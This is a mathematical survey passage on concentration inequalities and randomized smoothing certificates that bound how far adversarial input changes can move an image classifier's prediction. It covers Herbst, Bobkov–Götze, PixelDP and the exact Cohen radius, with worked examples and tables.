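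Even so, the variance of 0.06 cannot be used in the exponent. The maximum is at least the first coordinate, so E exp(λf(z)) ≥ exp(λ²/2), and the argument used for the ReLU shows that the best sub-Gaussian constant is again exactly 1. At d = 10⁶, the maximum exceeds its mean of about 4.86 by 2 or more with probability about 3 × 10⁻⁶. The theorem bounds this probability by 0.14, whereas a Gaussian tail bound with variance 0.06 would put it below 3 × 10⁻¹⁵.

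Tanguy proves the bound 6 exp(−ct√(ln d)), for some constant c > 0, which matches the small variance but falls exponentially in t, more slowly than a Gaussian tail. According to Valettas (2017), in *On the tightness of Gaussian concentration for convex functions*, the true exponent is, up to constants, the larger of t√(ln d) and t². Once t passes √(ln d), which is about 3.7 for a million coordinates, t² is the larger and the tail falls at the Gaussian rate.

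Valettas separates this case from one in which the average squared slope is far below L². An example of the second case is the 4-norm, the fourth root of the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates. Its Lipschitz constant is L = 1, but its slope is close to 1 only where one coordinate is much larger than the rest, which is rare under Gaussian noise. In 3,072 dimensions its average squared slope is about 0.05 and its variance about 0.02. The ReLU belongs mainly to the second case, since its average squared slope is 740 times smaller than L², while its variance is only 7 times smaller than its average squared slope.

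For convex functions, Valettas also shows that one can tell from the variance whether the theorem is loose. If the standard deviation is at least a fixed fraction of L, then f(z) differs from its median by tL or more with probability at least c₁ exp(−c₂t²), where c₁ and c₂ depend only on that fraction. In that case, only the theorem's constants can be improved.

A steep region can also be too small to matter. Fresen gives the example u(z) = ‖z‖ + max(0, ε − ‖z‖/ε), the length function with a small spike at the origin. For ε = 0.01, the spike is 0.01 high and raises the Lipschitz constant from 1 to 99. With L = 99, the theorem says that u exceeds its mean by at least 3 with probability at most 0.9995. But u never differs from ‖z‖ by more than 0.01, so applying the theorem to ‖z‖ bounds the same probability by exp(−2.99²/2) ≈ 0.011.

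### Using the distribution of slopes

One way to give rare slopes less influence is to stop Pisier's proof before its gradient step. In the form that Fresen quotes, the result is that for every convex function φ,

E φ(f(z) − f(y)) ≤ E φ((π/2) ‖∇f(z)‖ ξ),

where y is an independent copy of z and ξ is a standard normal number independent of z. Choosing φ(v) = exp(λv) and averaging over ξ gives

E exp(λ(f(z) − Ef(z))) ≤ E exp(π²λ²‖∇f(z)‖²/8).

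The bound no longer contains the Lipschitz constant L and instead weights each slope by its probability. Fresen thinks a concentration inequality should have this form, because L may depend on a set that the noise almost never reaches. For the ReLU, the right side is 1 + 0.00135(exp(π²λ²/8) − 1). This is close to 1 for small λ, but for large λ the exponential outweighs the factor 0.00135, and the bound becomes worse than the sharp one with L = 1.

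Fresen's own method changes the function where it is steep. It keeps f only on the set where the slope is at most some chosen level R. If this set is convex, f can be extended from it to the whole space with Lipschitz constant R. The theorem then applies to the new function, and the probability that the two functions differ at z is at most the probability that z falls outside the set. The set has to be convex because the slope alone doesn't limit how much f can differ across a gap. In Fresen's example, the region is shaped like a C whose ends nearly touch, and a function can rise slowly along the C and still take very different values at the two ends.

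The ReLU is flat on the convex set z ≤ 3, so the modified function is zero everywhere and the only term left in the bound is the probability of leaving the set. The table compares these bounds with Chebyshev's inequality.

| Bound on P(f(z) − Ef(z) ≥ t) for the ReLU | t = 1 | t = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with L = 1 | 0.61 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pisier's form | 0.16 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fresen's modification, R = 0 | 0.00135 | 0.00135 |
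| Chebyshev, true variance | 0.00020 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Exact probability | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

Chebyshev's inequality gives the best bound at t = 1, and the Lipschitz bound is best at t = 5. Paouris and Valettas (2016), in *A Gaussian small deviation inequality for convex functions*, suggest combining the two for large deviations above the median. They call the combination naive but know of norms for which it seems to give the right bound.

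### Lower tails of convex functions

Below the mean, the variance is enough if f is convex. Paouris and Valettas prove that for every convex f with finite variance C,

P(f(z) ≤ Ef(z) − t√C) ≤ exp(−t²/1000) for t > 1.

For a convex function, bounding deviations below the median requires no Lipschitz constant. The proof uses Ehrhard's inequality, which concerns the Gaussian probability of convex sets. The inequality implies that a convex function of a normal vector has the same distribution as a convex, non-decreasing function of a single standard normal variable. The slope of this one-variable function never decreases from left to right, so below the median it is at most the slope at the median, which is bounded by a multiple of √C. Above the median, the slope can rise to L, as it does for the ReLU.

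Chen (2023), in *A Gaussian Convexity for Logarithmic Moment Generating Functions*, improves the bound to exp(−t²/2) for every t > 0, which is the theorem's lower tail with √C in place of L. The main step is to show that K(λ)/λ is a convex function of λ. At λ = 0 this function has the value 0 and the slope C/2. A convex function lies above its tangent, so K(λ)/λ ≥ λC/2. Multiplying by a negative λ reverses the inequality and gives

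K(λ) ≤ λ²C/2 for λ ≤ 0,

which is the sub-Gaussian condition with s² = C. For positive λ the inequality keeps its direction, so it gives only a lower limit on K(λ), and the ReLU shows that the upper side can need a far larger constant. For concave functions the two sides change places.

Later work stays within these limits. *The small ball problem for the Brownian sheet* (2026) proves another lower-tail bound for convex functions. If f is shifted so that E exp(f) = 1, the bound depends only on the second moment of exp(f). *Hypercontractivity and Lower Deviation Estimates in Normed Spaces* (2019) notes that nobody knows whether the variance bound holds for noise that isn't close to Gaussian.

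### Why a neural network gets no free variance bound

Smoothing uses Gaussian noise, but networks are rarely convex, because they add up ReLUs with both positive and negative weights. A rarely active unit can produce a long upper tail if its weight is positive, or a long lower tail if its weight is negative.

Convexity would also help with the lower tail, when the defender needs to control the upper one, because a lower limit on a class score fails if the sampled average is too high. The variance controls the upper tail for concave scores but not for convex ones. Suppose the score is the ReLU max(z − 3, 0), the defender knows C exactly, and the lower limit is A − √(2C ln(1/α)/n), where A is the average of n outputs. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.001, this limit exceeds g several times as often as α allows. On average, only about 1.35 of the 1,000 copies pass the threshold, so a few extra ones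 can push A too high.

For the concave score 1 − max(z − 3, 0), Chen's bound makes the same formula valid if C is the true variance, but the defender has only an estimate. With probability 0.26, none of the 1,000 copies has z above 3. Every output is then 1, the sample variance is zero, and the formula gives a lower limit of 1. This limit is false because the true smoothed output is 0.9996, and the error occurs 260 times as often as intended.

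Pisier's form has the same difficulty, because the defender would have to estimate the distribution of the slope. If every sample misses the steep region, every measured slope is zero as well. With the threshold at 5, even 100,000 copies would miss the region 97% of the time. Excluding a rare and very steep region requires a bound on the slope that holds everywhere, which is the Lipschitz constant. Fresen's method also requires a bound on the probability of the steep region, and the region where a network is flat need not be convex.

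Using L is safe but can make the bound loose. For the ReLU with a threshold of 3, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001, the Lipschitz bound subtracts 0.037 from the average, while the standard deviation of that average is 0.00014. To subtract an amount closer to the standard deviation, the defender needs another fact about the outputs, such as a known range. If every output lies between 0 and 1, the defender can use the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the sample variance and adds a term for rare values that the sample may have missed.

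## From tail bounds to a bound on how far the average moves, from the 1990s

The tail bounds so far control the sampling error at one fixed input. They also limit how far the average moves, |g(x + δ) − g(x)|, if we treat a change of input as a change in the distribution of the noisy copies. The noisy copies follow P = N(x, σ²I) at x and Q = N(x + δ, σ²I) at x + δ. Both averages use the same base model f and differ only in how they weight its outputs.

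### From relative entropy to movement

A standard measure of how far Q is from P is the relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(Q‖P) = E_Q log(q/p),

where p and q are the two densities and E_Q is the average under Q. It is zero only if the distributions are the same. For our two Gaussians, log(q/p) at a point w is (2δ·(w − x) − ‖δ‖²)/(2σ²). Under Q, the mean of w − x is δ, and so

D(Q‖P) = ‖δ‖²/(2σ²).

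The relative entropy does not depend on the number of coordinates in the input. With σ = 0.5, for example, a change of length 0.4 always gives a relative entropy of 0.32.

To connect this number with f, rewrite the moment generating function under P as an average under Q and apply Jensen's inequality to the logarithm:

log E_P exp(λ(f − E_P f)) = log E_Q[exp(λ(f − E_P f)) p/q] ≥ λ(E_Q f − E_P f) − D(Q‖P).

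*Sub-Gaussian and subexponential fluctuation-response inequalities* (Wang, 2020) uses this argument to bound how much a physical average, such as an energy, responds to a disturbance. The inequality holds for every Q, with equality when q is proportional to p·exp(λf), the reweighting from Herbst's argument. The left side is therefore the maximum of the right side over all Q, which is the Donsker–Varadhan formula.

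Now suppose that f(x + e) is sub-Gaussian with constant s. The left side is then at most λ²s²/2, and for λ > 0 we get

E_Q f − E_P f ≤ λs²/2 + D(Q‖P)/λ.

The best choice is λ = √(2D(Q‖P))/s, which makes the right side s√(2D(Q‖P)). The same argument for −f covers movement in the other direction. Inserting the relative entropy of the shifted Gaussians gives

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ s‖δ‖/σ.

This bound holds for every δ, including one an adversary chose with full knowledge of f. It uses s at only one of the two inputs. Since the relative entropy is the same in both directions, the defender can use s at the received input without seeing the clean one.

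### The Bobkov–Götze theorem

For a single function, the converse also holds. If E_Q f − E_P f ≤ s√(2D(Q‖P)) for every Q, then the Donsker–Varadhan formula bounds the logarithm of the moment generating function of f − E_P f by the maximum of λs√(2D) − D over all D ≥ 0. This maximum is λ²s²/2, so f satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition for positive λ. Boucheron and colleagues call this equivalence a transportation lemma.

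Bobkov and Gotze (1999), in *Exponential integrability and transportation cost related to logarithmic sobolev inequalities*, studied the corresponding question for all Lipschitz functions at once. Their theorem uses the transport distance W(Q, P), which is the smallest average distance between paired draws from Q and P, over all ways of pairing them. Kantorovich and Rubinstein proved that W(Q, P) is also the largest difference E_Q f − E_P f among all functions f with Lipschitz constant 1.

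The Bobkov–Götze theorem says that, for a given P and s, two statements are equivalent:

- Every function with Lipschitz constant 1 is sub-Gaussian under P with constant s.
- W(Q, P) ≤ s√(2D(Q‖P)) for every distribution Q.

*Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) sets out the proof, which combines the two formulas. The first statement bounds how far each function's average moves, and the largest of these movements is W(Q, P), so it also bounds W(Q, P). Conversely, a bound on W(Q, P) limits how far every function's average moves, and the Donsker–Varadhan formula converts this limit into a bound on the moment generating function.

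Katalin Marton derived concentration from transport inequalities in the 1980s. According to *On Concentration Inequalities for Vector-Valued Lipschitz Functions* (2021), Bobkov and Götze extended her argument into an equivalence. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities and Their Communication and Information-Theoretic Applications* (2015) quotes a stronger inequality that Talagrand proved for standard normal noise. The inequality bounds the root-mean-square distance within pairs, which is at least as large as the average distance, by √(2D(Q‖P)). This gives another proof of the concentration theorem with the sharp constant.

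### The same noise at both inputs

For a base model with Lipschitz constant L, the concentration theorem gives s = Lσ. The noise level then cancels from the movement bound, which becomes

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖.

But this takes only one line to prove. Use the same noise draw e at both inputs:

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| = |E[f(x + δ + e) − f(x + e)]| ≤ L‖δ‖.

The two points inside the brackets always differ by δ, so the outputs differ by at most L‖δ‖, and so do their averages. This holds for any noise, Gaussian or not, as long as the averages exist.

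If the global Lipschitz constant is all we know about f, the concentration theorem does not improve the bound on how far the average moves. The defender still needs the theorem to bound the sampling error, because there the random outputs are compared with their mean and there is no second point to pair them with.

A linear function with Lipschitz constant L changes by exactly L‖δ‖ when δ points along its gradient, so neither route can give a smaller bound that holds for all functions with that constant. The longer route is useful only when we know an s smaller than Lσ.

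### Outputs with a known range

The most useful case is a base model with outputs between 0 and 1, such as a class probability or a vote. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable with values between a and b is sub-Gaussian with constant (b − a)/2. Here that means s ≤ 1/2, and so

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖/(2σ).

The bound ‖δ‖/(2σ) holds even if f is discontinuous and so has no finite Lipschitz constant. It is smaller than L‖δ‖ whenever L exceeds 1/(2σ), which is 1 at σ = 0.5. If g(x) = 0.8, for example, the smoothed score stays above one half for every change shorter than 0.6σ. The exact slope bound for outputs between 0 and 1, derived in the next section, is about 0.4/σ rather than 0.5/σ.

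The same bound follows from Pinsker's inequality, by which the probabilities of any event under P and Q differ by at most √(D(Q‖P)/2). *Measure concentration and the weak Pinsker property* (2017) points out that Pinsker's inequality is equivalent to Hoeffding's lemma, by the special case of the Bobkov–Götze theorem in which any two different points are at distance 1.

For votes, one can do better, because the share μ of noisy copies that vote for the class determines the whole distribution. At μ = 0.999, the formula for the smallest s² gives s = 0.27. An adversary must bring the share down to one half, which takes a change of at least 1.86σ, compared with 1.00σ if we use only s ≤ 1/2. Boucheron and colleagues also prove a stronger form of Pinsker's inequality. If an event has probability μ under P and ν under Q, then

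ν log(ν/μ) + (1 − ν) log((1 − ν)/(1 − μ)) ≤ D(Q‖P).

With μ = 0.999 and ν = 0.5, the left side is 2.76 and the required change grows to 2.35σ, still below the exact answer of 3.09σ. The gap remains because the relative entropy bound covers every distribution Q at a given distance from P, while the adversary can only shift a Gaussian.

### Why the variance is not enough here either

The variance, C, matters in these bounds only for small changes. In *How biased is your model?*, Gourgoulias, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2017) bound the error in an average computed from an inaccurate statistical model. The error is at most √(2C·D(Q‖P)) plus a remainder of order D(Q‖P). In our setting, the first term is √C‖δ‖/σ, which is the movement bound with √C in place of s, but it isn't a valid bound without the remainder.

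The ReLU max(z − 3, 0) shows that √C‖δ‖/σ can fail as a bound when C is the variance. Take σ = 1 and shift the input by 2, towards the threshold. The smoothed output rises by 0.083, but √C‖δ‖/σ is only 0.029. The Lipschitz bound is 2, which is valid but far too large. Using the exact moment generating function instead of a sub-Gaussian bound on it gives 0.40. Gourgoulias and colleagues prove that some distribution Q attains this last bound, but Q is a reweighted Gaussian, not a shifted one. A valid bound with the variance requires a different measure of distance, the chi-square divergence, which a later section covers.

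### Why samples do not reveal s

Estimating s from the same noisy outputs that the defender averages can give a value that is too small, which makes the certificate false because the movement bound is proportional to s. The smallest s² is the largest value of 2K(λ)/λ² over all λ, where K is the logarithm of the moment generating function. The estimate replaces K with its sample version and maximises. For the ReLU, whose true s² is 1, this typically gives about 0.04 with 10,000 noisy copies and 0.12 with a million. Even a trillion copies would give only about 0.3.

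Rohwer, Angeletti and Touchette (2014) explain in *Convergence of large deviation estimators* that when λ is large, the largest sampled value dominates the sample average of exp(λX). For a standard normal X, the values that determine the true average lie near λ, so the sample has to include some of them. With n samples, this limits λ to the order of √(ln n). Ordinary error bars fail at half that limit, because the variance of exp(λX) depends on the moment generating function at 2λ.

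Liu, Xu and Xing (2026), in *Estimation of the sub-Gaussian Parameter*, prove that over all sub-Gaussian distributions with s² below a fixed limit, the worst-case error of any estimator of s² stays above some positive number however large n is. Their proof compares a distribution that takes two values with equal probability to a mixture of two such distributions, one with its values further apart than the other. If the mixture draws from the wider one rarely enough, the samples hardly ever show whether they came from the mixture or the single distribution, though the two have different values of s².

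Knowing that the outputs lie between −1 and 1 does not help much. The worst-case error with n samples still shrinks only like 1/√(ln n), so increasing n from 10,000 to 100 million reduces it by about 30%.

Liu and colleagues' estimator converges for any fixed sub-Gaussian distribution, and for many it converges at the usual rate of 1/√n. They also give a confidence interval, but it is valid only in the limit of large n, under conditions that they say are hard to check from data. A certificate needs a guarantee at the n the defender used. Gourgoulias and colleagues avoid estimating the moment generating function because doing so can take a lot of data, and rely instead on known facts such as the range. For a vote, however, a confidence limit on one number, μ, is enough to bound s.

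### Random changes and adversarial changes

A tail bound can also certify that a random change to the input is unlikely to alter the prediction. *PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018), an early example, draws the change from a known distribution and computes a lower bound on the probability that the predicted class keeps a positive margin over another class. The guarantee applies to the base model itself, without smoothing.

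The method builds on tools for worst-case certificates, such as Fast-Lin and CROWN. For all inputs within ε of x in every coordinate, these tools find a linear function that lies below the margin. Let h be its value at x and a its vector of weights. The worst change lowers the linear function by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so a worst-case certificate requires h to exceed that amount. If the coordinates instead change independently and symmetrically within ±ε, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the linear function falls to zero or below by

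exp(−h²/(2ε²‖a‖²)).

This stays below 0.0001 if h is at least 4.29ε‖a‖. The threshold depends on the Euclidean length ‖a‖ rather than the sum of absolute weights, which can be far larger, because random changes in different coordinates mostly cancel.

In the experiments, at a probability of 99.99%, this raised the average radius ε by 79%, from 0.0275 to 0.0491, on a small two-layer network for handwritten digits, but by only 16% on a five-layer CIFAR-10 network. The linear bounds seem to limit the method, since they get worse as ε grows. For the small network, lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% increased ε only to 0.0531. In the conference version, also titled *PROVEN*, Weng (2019) reports radii about 1.8 times those of CROWN and 3.5 times those of another worst-case tool, CNN-Cert.

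The 2018 results for Gaussian noise are only approximate, because the linear bounds hold inside the box of half-width ε and Gaussian noise can leave it. Weng and colleagues keep the standard deviation of each coordinate at or below ε/3 so that a single coordinate stays inside at least 99.7% of the time. But a digit image has 784 pixels, and if the noise is independent with standard deviation ε/3, all of them stay inside only about 12% of the time.

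The theorem of Weng and colleagues covers only inputs drawn from the chosen distribution, although their abstract describes the guarantee as covering "any" perturbation within the norm limit. In the linear model with 10,000 coordinates and output 0.3, every weight is 0.01, so the absolute sum of the weights is 100 and ‖a‖ = 1. An adversary can change the prediction by subtracting slightly more than 0.003 from every coordinate. PROVEN's formula gives a radius of 0.07 at 99.99%, about 23 times as large. Both numbers are correct, since the guarantee allows the prediction to change in up to 0.01% of the larger box, measured by volume, and an adversary can pick a point there.

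PROVEN's radius is thus suited to changes that nobody chooses, such as rounding errors or background noise, which Weng and colleagues give as examples.

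## The first smoothing certificates, 2018 to 2020

A network's Lipschitz constant is hard to bound tightly, and a base model that outputs votes has no finite Lipschitz constant. The first smoothing certificates therefore require only that the base model's outputs lie between 0 and 1, and all the smoothness comes from the noise. We write p_A for the exact smoothed output of the winning class at x, and p_B for that of the runner-up.

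### A certificate from differential privacy

The first smoothing certificate came from research on differential privacy, which limits what the output of a randomised computation can reveal about any one person's record in a database. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. They called the method PixelDP.

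A randomised function A is private with parameters β and γ if, for any two inputs x and x′ within a stated distance and any set S of outputs,

P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^β P(A(x′) ∈ S) + γ.

For outputs between 0 and 1, the expected output is the integral of P(A(x) > t) over t from 0 to 1. Applying the condition at each t gives

E A(x) ≤ e^β E A(x′) + γ.

So an adversary can lower the winning class's smoothed output to (p_A − γ)/e^β at worst, and can raise the runner-up's to e^β p_B + γ at most. The prediction survives if

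p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β)γ.

Gaussian noise satisfies the privacy condition for changes of length ‖δ‖ with γ = 1.25 exp(−σ²β²/(2‖δ‖²)), for β ≤ 1. The defender chooses the β that certifies the largest radius. This condition is deterministic even though γ is positive, and the risk α comes only from estimating p_A and p_B by sampling.

Privacy also survives any later computation on the noisy data, so Lecuyer and colleagues needed a Lipschitz constant only for the layers before the noise. If the noise is added directly to the pixels, that constant is 1. For ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing image classifier. They added the noise after the autoencoder's first layer, so they had to control the slope of only that layer. Otherwise, training would have scaled up the layer's output until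 the noise no longer mattered.

PixelDP gave the first certificates for a network of ImageNet scale. It certified that 60% of test images would stay correctly classified under any change of length up to 0.1, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on clean images fell by 8.5 percentage points.

The radius is small partly because of the limit on β. Even if the classifier assigns every noisy copy to the same class, the certified radius is at most 0.57σ. Li and colleagues obtained a larger radius later in 2018 using Rényi divergences, a family of distances between distributions that includes relative entropy.

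### The exact radius

Cohen and colleagues computed the worst case exactly, using the fact that the adversary can only shift a Gaussian.

As before, P = N(x, σ²I) and Q = N(x + δ, σ²I) are the distributions of the noisy copies before and after the change. The set of points where the base model predicts the winning class has probability p_A under P. Among all sets with that probability, the worst case is the one with the lowest probability under Q.

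The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about statistical tests, answers this. Rank the points by the density ratio q/p and fill the set from the lowest ratio upwards until its probability under P reaches p_A. Any other set with the same probability under P must replace some of these points with points of a higher ratio, so its probability under Q is at least as high. For the two Gaussians, the ratio at a point w depends only on how far w lies in the direction of δ. The worst set is thus a half-space with its boundary perpendicular to δ. It contains the points with δ·(w − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p_A), and its probability under Q is

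Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With two classes, the prediction holds while this exceeds one half, that is, for ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, the same argument shows that the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The two shares can meet only when ‖δ‖ reaches

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, this radius is 0.64.

No method that uses only p_A and p_B can certify a radius larger than R. If p_A + p_B ≤ 1, the two worst-case half-spaces do not overlap, so a single base model can predict A on one and B on the other. For that model, any perturbation longer than R in the chosen direction flips the smoothed prediction.

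For a two-class linear model, the formula recovers the true distance to the boundary. In the earlier linear example, the output is 0.3, the slope is 1 and σ = 0.5. The model classifies a fraction Φ(0.6), about 73%, of the noisy copies as "yes", so R = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The defender can compute this radius from that fraction and σ, without knowing the slope.

Half-spaces are also the extremal sets in Gaussian isoperimetry. Among sets of equal probability, they gain the least probability when enlarged, and the smoothing certificate uses the fact that their probability can change the most when shifted. Shifting a half-space outward by t, perpendicular to its boundary, gives the same set as enlarging it by t. So for any set of probability p under standard normal noise, Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + t) is an upper limit on its probability after a shift of length t and a lower limit after an enlargement by t.

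The isoperimetric theorem therefore applies to an adversary who sees the noise first. Suppose 10% of the noisy copies are wrong and σ = 0.5. An adversary who must choose a change of length 0.64 before the noise is drawn can make at most half of the copies wrong. If the adversary can instead adapt the change to each noise draw, it can make at least half of them wrong, whatever the base model. The certificate needs only the first bound, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma is enough to prove.

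Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, so the certified radius can grow with resolution even though the formula does not contain the number of pixels. This addresses the concern that a fixed radius may give less protection on a larger image. If an image's height and width double and the base model averages each two-by-two block of pixels, the averaging halves the standard deviation of the noise. The defender can then double σ without changing the votes, which doubles the certified radius.

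### The same radius as a Lipschitz property

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, derived the same radius from the slope of the smoothed output. The starting point is a formula for its gradient, known as Stein's lemma:

∇g(x) = E[f(x + e) e]/σ².

The smoothed prediction g(x) is the integral of the base model f against the Gaussian density centred at x. Differentiating the density gives the gradient of g, so f need not be differentiable or even continuous.

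Let u be any direction of length 1. The slope of g in that direction is E[f(x + e)(u·e)]/σ². If all we know is that f lies between 0 and 1, this is largest when f is 1 wherever u·e is positive and 0 elsewhere. The product u·e is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and its positive part has mean σ/√(2π). Hence

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.4/σ.

The constant in the lemma that Salman and colleagues print is twice as large, because their proof uses only |f| ≤ 1.

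This flat bound allows the same slope everywhere. But the f that attains it has g(x) = ½, and a smoothed output near 0 or 1 cannot be so steep. To take this into account, hold g(x) = p fixed and again look for the steepest case. Let h be 1 where u·e ≥ c and 0 elsewhere, with c = −σΦ⁻¹(p), so that h also has mean p. Where u·e is above c, h is 1 and f is at most 1. Where it is below c, h is 0 and f is at least 0. Either way,

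(h − f)(u·e − c) ≥ 0.

Take the expectation. The term with c vanishes because f and h have the same mean, which leaves E[f(u·e)] ≤ E[h(u·e)]. The steepest case is again a half-space. Integrating the Gaussian density over it gives

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ Φ′(Φ⁻¹(g(x)))/σ,

where Φ′(v) = exp(−v²/2)/√(2π) is the standard normal density. By the chain rule, the gradient of Φ⁻¹(g(x)) is ∇g(x) divided by Φ′(Φ⁻¹(g(x))), and so its length is at most 1/σ. In other words, Φ⁻¹(g(x)) is (1/σ)-Lipschitz.

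Changing the input by δ lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by at most the same amount. The order of the two classes therefore cannot change while 2‖δ‖/σ is smaller than Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B), which gives a certified radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

For p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, the flat bound limits the slope to 0.80. The sharper bound limits it to 0.35 at g = 0.9, rising to 0.80 as the output approaches one half. Under the sharper bound, an adversary must therefore move the input at least 0.64 to lower the output from 0.9 to 0.5, compared with 0.4/0.80, or about 0.50, under the flat bound. The table compares the four certificates for two classes.

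| Certified radius at σ = 0.5 | p_A = 0.6 | p_A = 0.9 | p_A = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Rényi divergences | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.29 |
| Flat slope bound | 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Exact radius | 0.127 | 0.64 | 1.55 |

The flat bound gives almost the full radius when the vote is close, because the output then stays near one half. As p_A approaches 1, the radius from the flat bound approaches 1.25σ while the exact radius grows without limit, so the flat bound loses most of the radius when the vote is nearly unanimous.

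### Counting votes and averaging scores

All of these formulas use the exact p_A, which the defender has to estimate. For hard votes, Cohen and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval. The number of votes for a class among n independent noisy copies follows a binomial distribution whose only unknown is the true share p_A. If k copies vote for the class, the lower limit is the value of p at which k or more votes would have probability exactly α. The true share lies below this limit only when the count falls in the top α of its distribution, which happens with probability at most α. The argument holds for every n because it doesn't rely on a normal approximation.

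The defender has to guess the winning class from one set of noisy copies and count its votes on a separate set. If the defender used the same copies for both, they would choose the class for its high count and then treat that count as if it had not been selected that way.

Suppose the base model assigns the class to 90,000 of 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. The lower limit on the class probability is 0.897, and at σ = 0.5 the radius falls from 0.641 to 0.632. Sampling reduces the radius far more when the class probability is close to 1. If all n copies are assigned the same class, the lower limit is α^(1/n), so 100,000 copies certify a radius of only 3.81σ, even if the base model predicts that class everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Certifying 5σ would take about 24 million copies, all assigned the same class.

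Cohen and colleagues also set the upper limit on the runner-up's probability to one minus the lower limit on the winner's. This avoids a second estimate but discards information when the remaining votes are spread over many classes. Delattre and colleagues note that the loss is worst at high noise levels. With p_A = 0.45, p_B = 0.05 and σ = 0.5, the exact radius is 0.38, but the procedure abstains because the winner has less than half of the votes.

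Lecuyer and colleagues average scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, and use Hoeffding's inequality, which follows from Hoeffding's lemma. The Clopper–Pearson interval does not apply because such scores do not follow a binomial distribution.

To prove the lemma for a variable X between 0 and 1, let K(λ) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of X − EX. Its second derivative is the variance of X after reweighting each value in proportion to exp(λX). The reweighted variable still lies between 0 and 1, so it is never more than ½ from the midpoint and its variance is at most ¼. Since K and its first derivative are zero at λ = 0, integrating twice gives K(λ) ≤ λ²/8, which is the sub-Gaussian condition with s = ½.

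The average A of n scores is then sub-Gaussian with constant 1/(2√n), and the Chernoff step gives P(A − g(x) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²). Setting the right side equal to α yields

g(x) ≥ A − √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − α.

The subtracted term, Hoeffding's shift, depends on the base model only through the range of its scores, so it is the same whether the scores vary a lot or hardly at all within that range. Like the Lipschitz constant in Herbst's argument, the range gives a bound that holds under every reweighting, including those that put most of the weight on rare values.

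With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's inequality shifts the average score down by 0.0059. An average score of 0.9 then certifies a radius of 0.624 at σ = 0.5, close to the 0.632 from votes. But if every score equals 1, Hoeffding's inequality certifies only 2.52σ, compared with 3.81σ for the Clopper–Pearson interval on unanimous votes, because the shift allows for a variance of ¼ even though the scores have not varied. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore mention an empirical Bernstein bound as an alternative.

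A defender who compares several classes needs limits that hold for all of them at once. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of m limits fails is at most the sum of their separate risks, so giving each limit a risk of α/m keeps the total risk at or below α. For upper and lower limits on k classes, the shift becomes √(ln(2k/α)/(2n)), which is 0.13 for 1,000 classes, a total risk of 0.05 and 300 copies. Lecuyer and colleagues nonetheless found that a few hundred copies were enough to keep a large fraction of their certified predictions.

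In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) applied smoothing certificates to saliency maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. An adversary can distort these maps without changing the predicted class. Their theorem extends the exact radius to any two smoothed outputs between 0 and 1, even if they are not shares of the same vote. They use it to derive a lower bound on how many of the K most important pixels stay in the top K under attack.

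An ImageNet picture has 150,528 pixel values, counting the three colours separately. With 50 noisy copies, the number suggested for the original saliency-map smoothing method, and a risk of 0.05, Hoeffding's shift is 0.395. Because both compared outputs may be off by that much, the certificate needs a gap of at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, the shift falls to 0.031. The number of outputs affects the shift much less than the number of copies does, because the number of outputs enters only through the logarithm. For a lower limit on a single output at the same risk, the shift would be only 2.3 times smaller.

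Certificates for ordinary saliency maps were nearly useless because most of the smoothed values were too close together. Levine and colleagues got useful certificates by setting a chosen top fraction of the values in each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. Each pixel's score is then the fraction of noisy maps in which it was set to 1, and the gaps between scores are wider.

### Results on ImageNet

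The exact radius made certificates on ImageNet much larger. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of a sample of 500 test images as correctly classified for every change of length up to 0.5, five times the length in PixelDP's headline result. With noise level σ = 0.25, accuracy without an attack was 67%. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. At σ = 1, they certified 12% of the images for changes of length up to 3, and accuracy without an attack fell to 44%. A change of length 1 can alter 100 pixels by 25 steps each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

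They also compared smoothing with a method that bounds the network's global Lipschitz constant, using photographs of house numbers. Smoothing certified more images, but its base network was larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the certificate.

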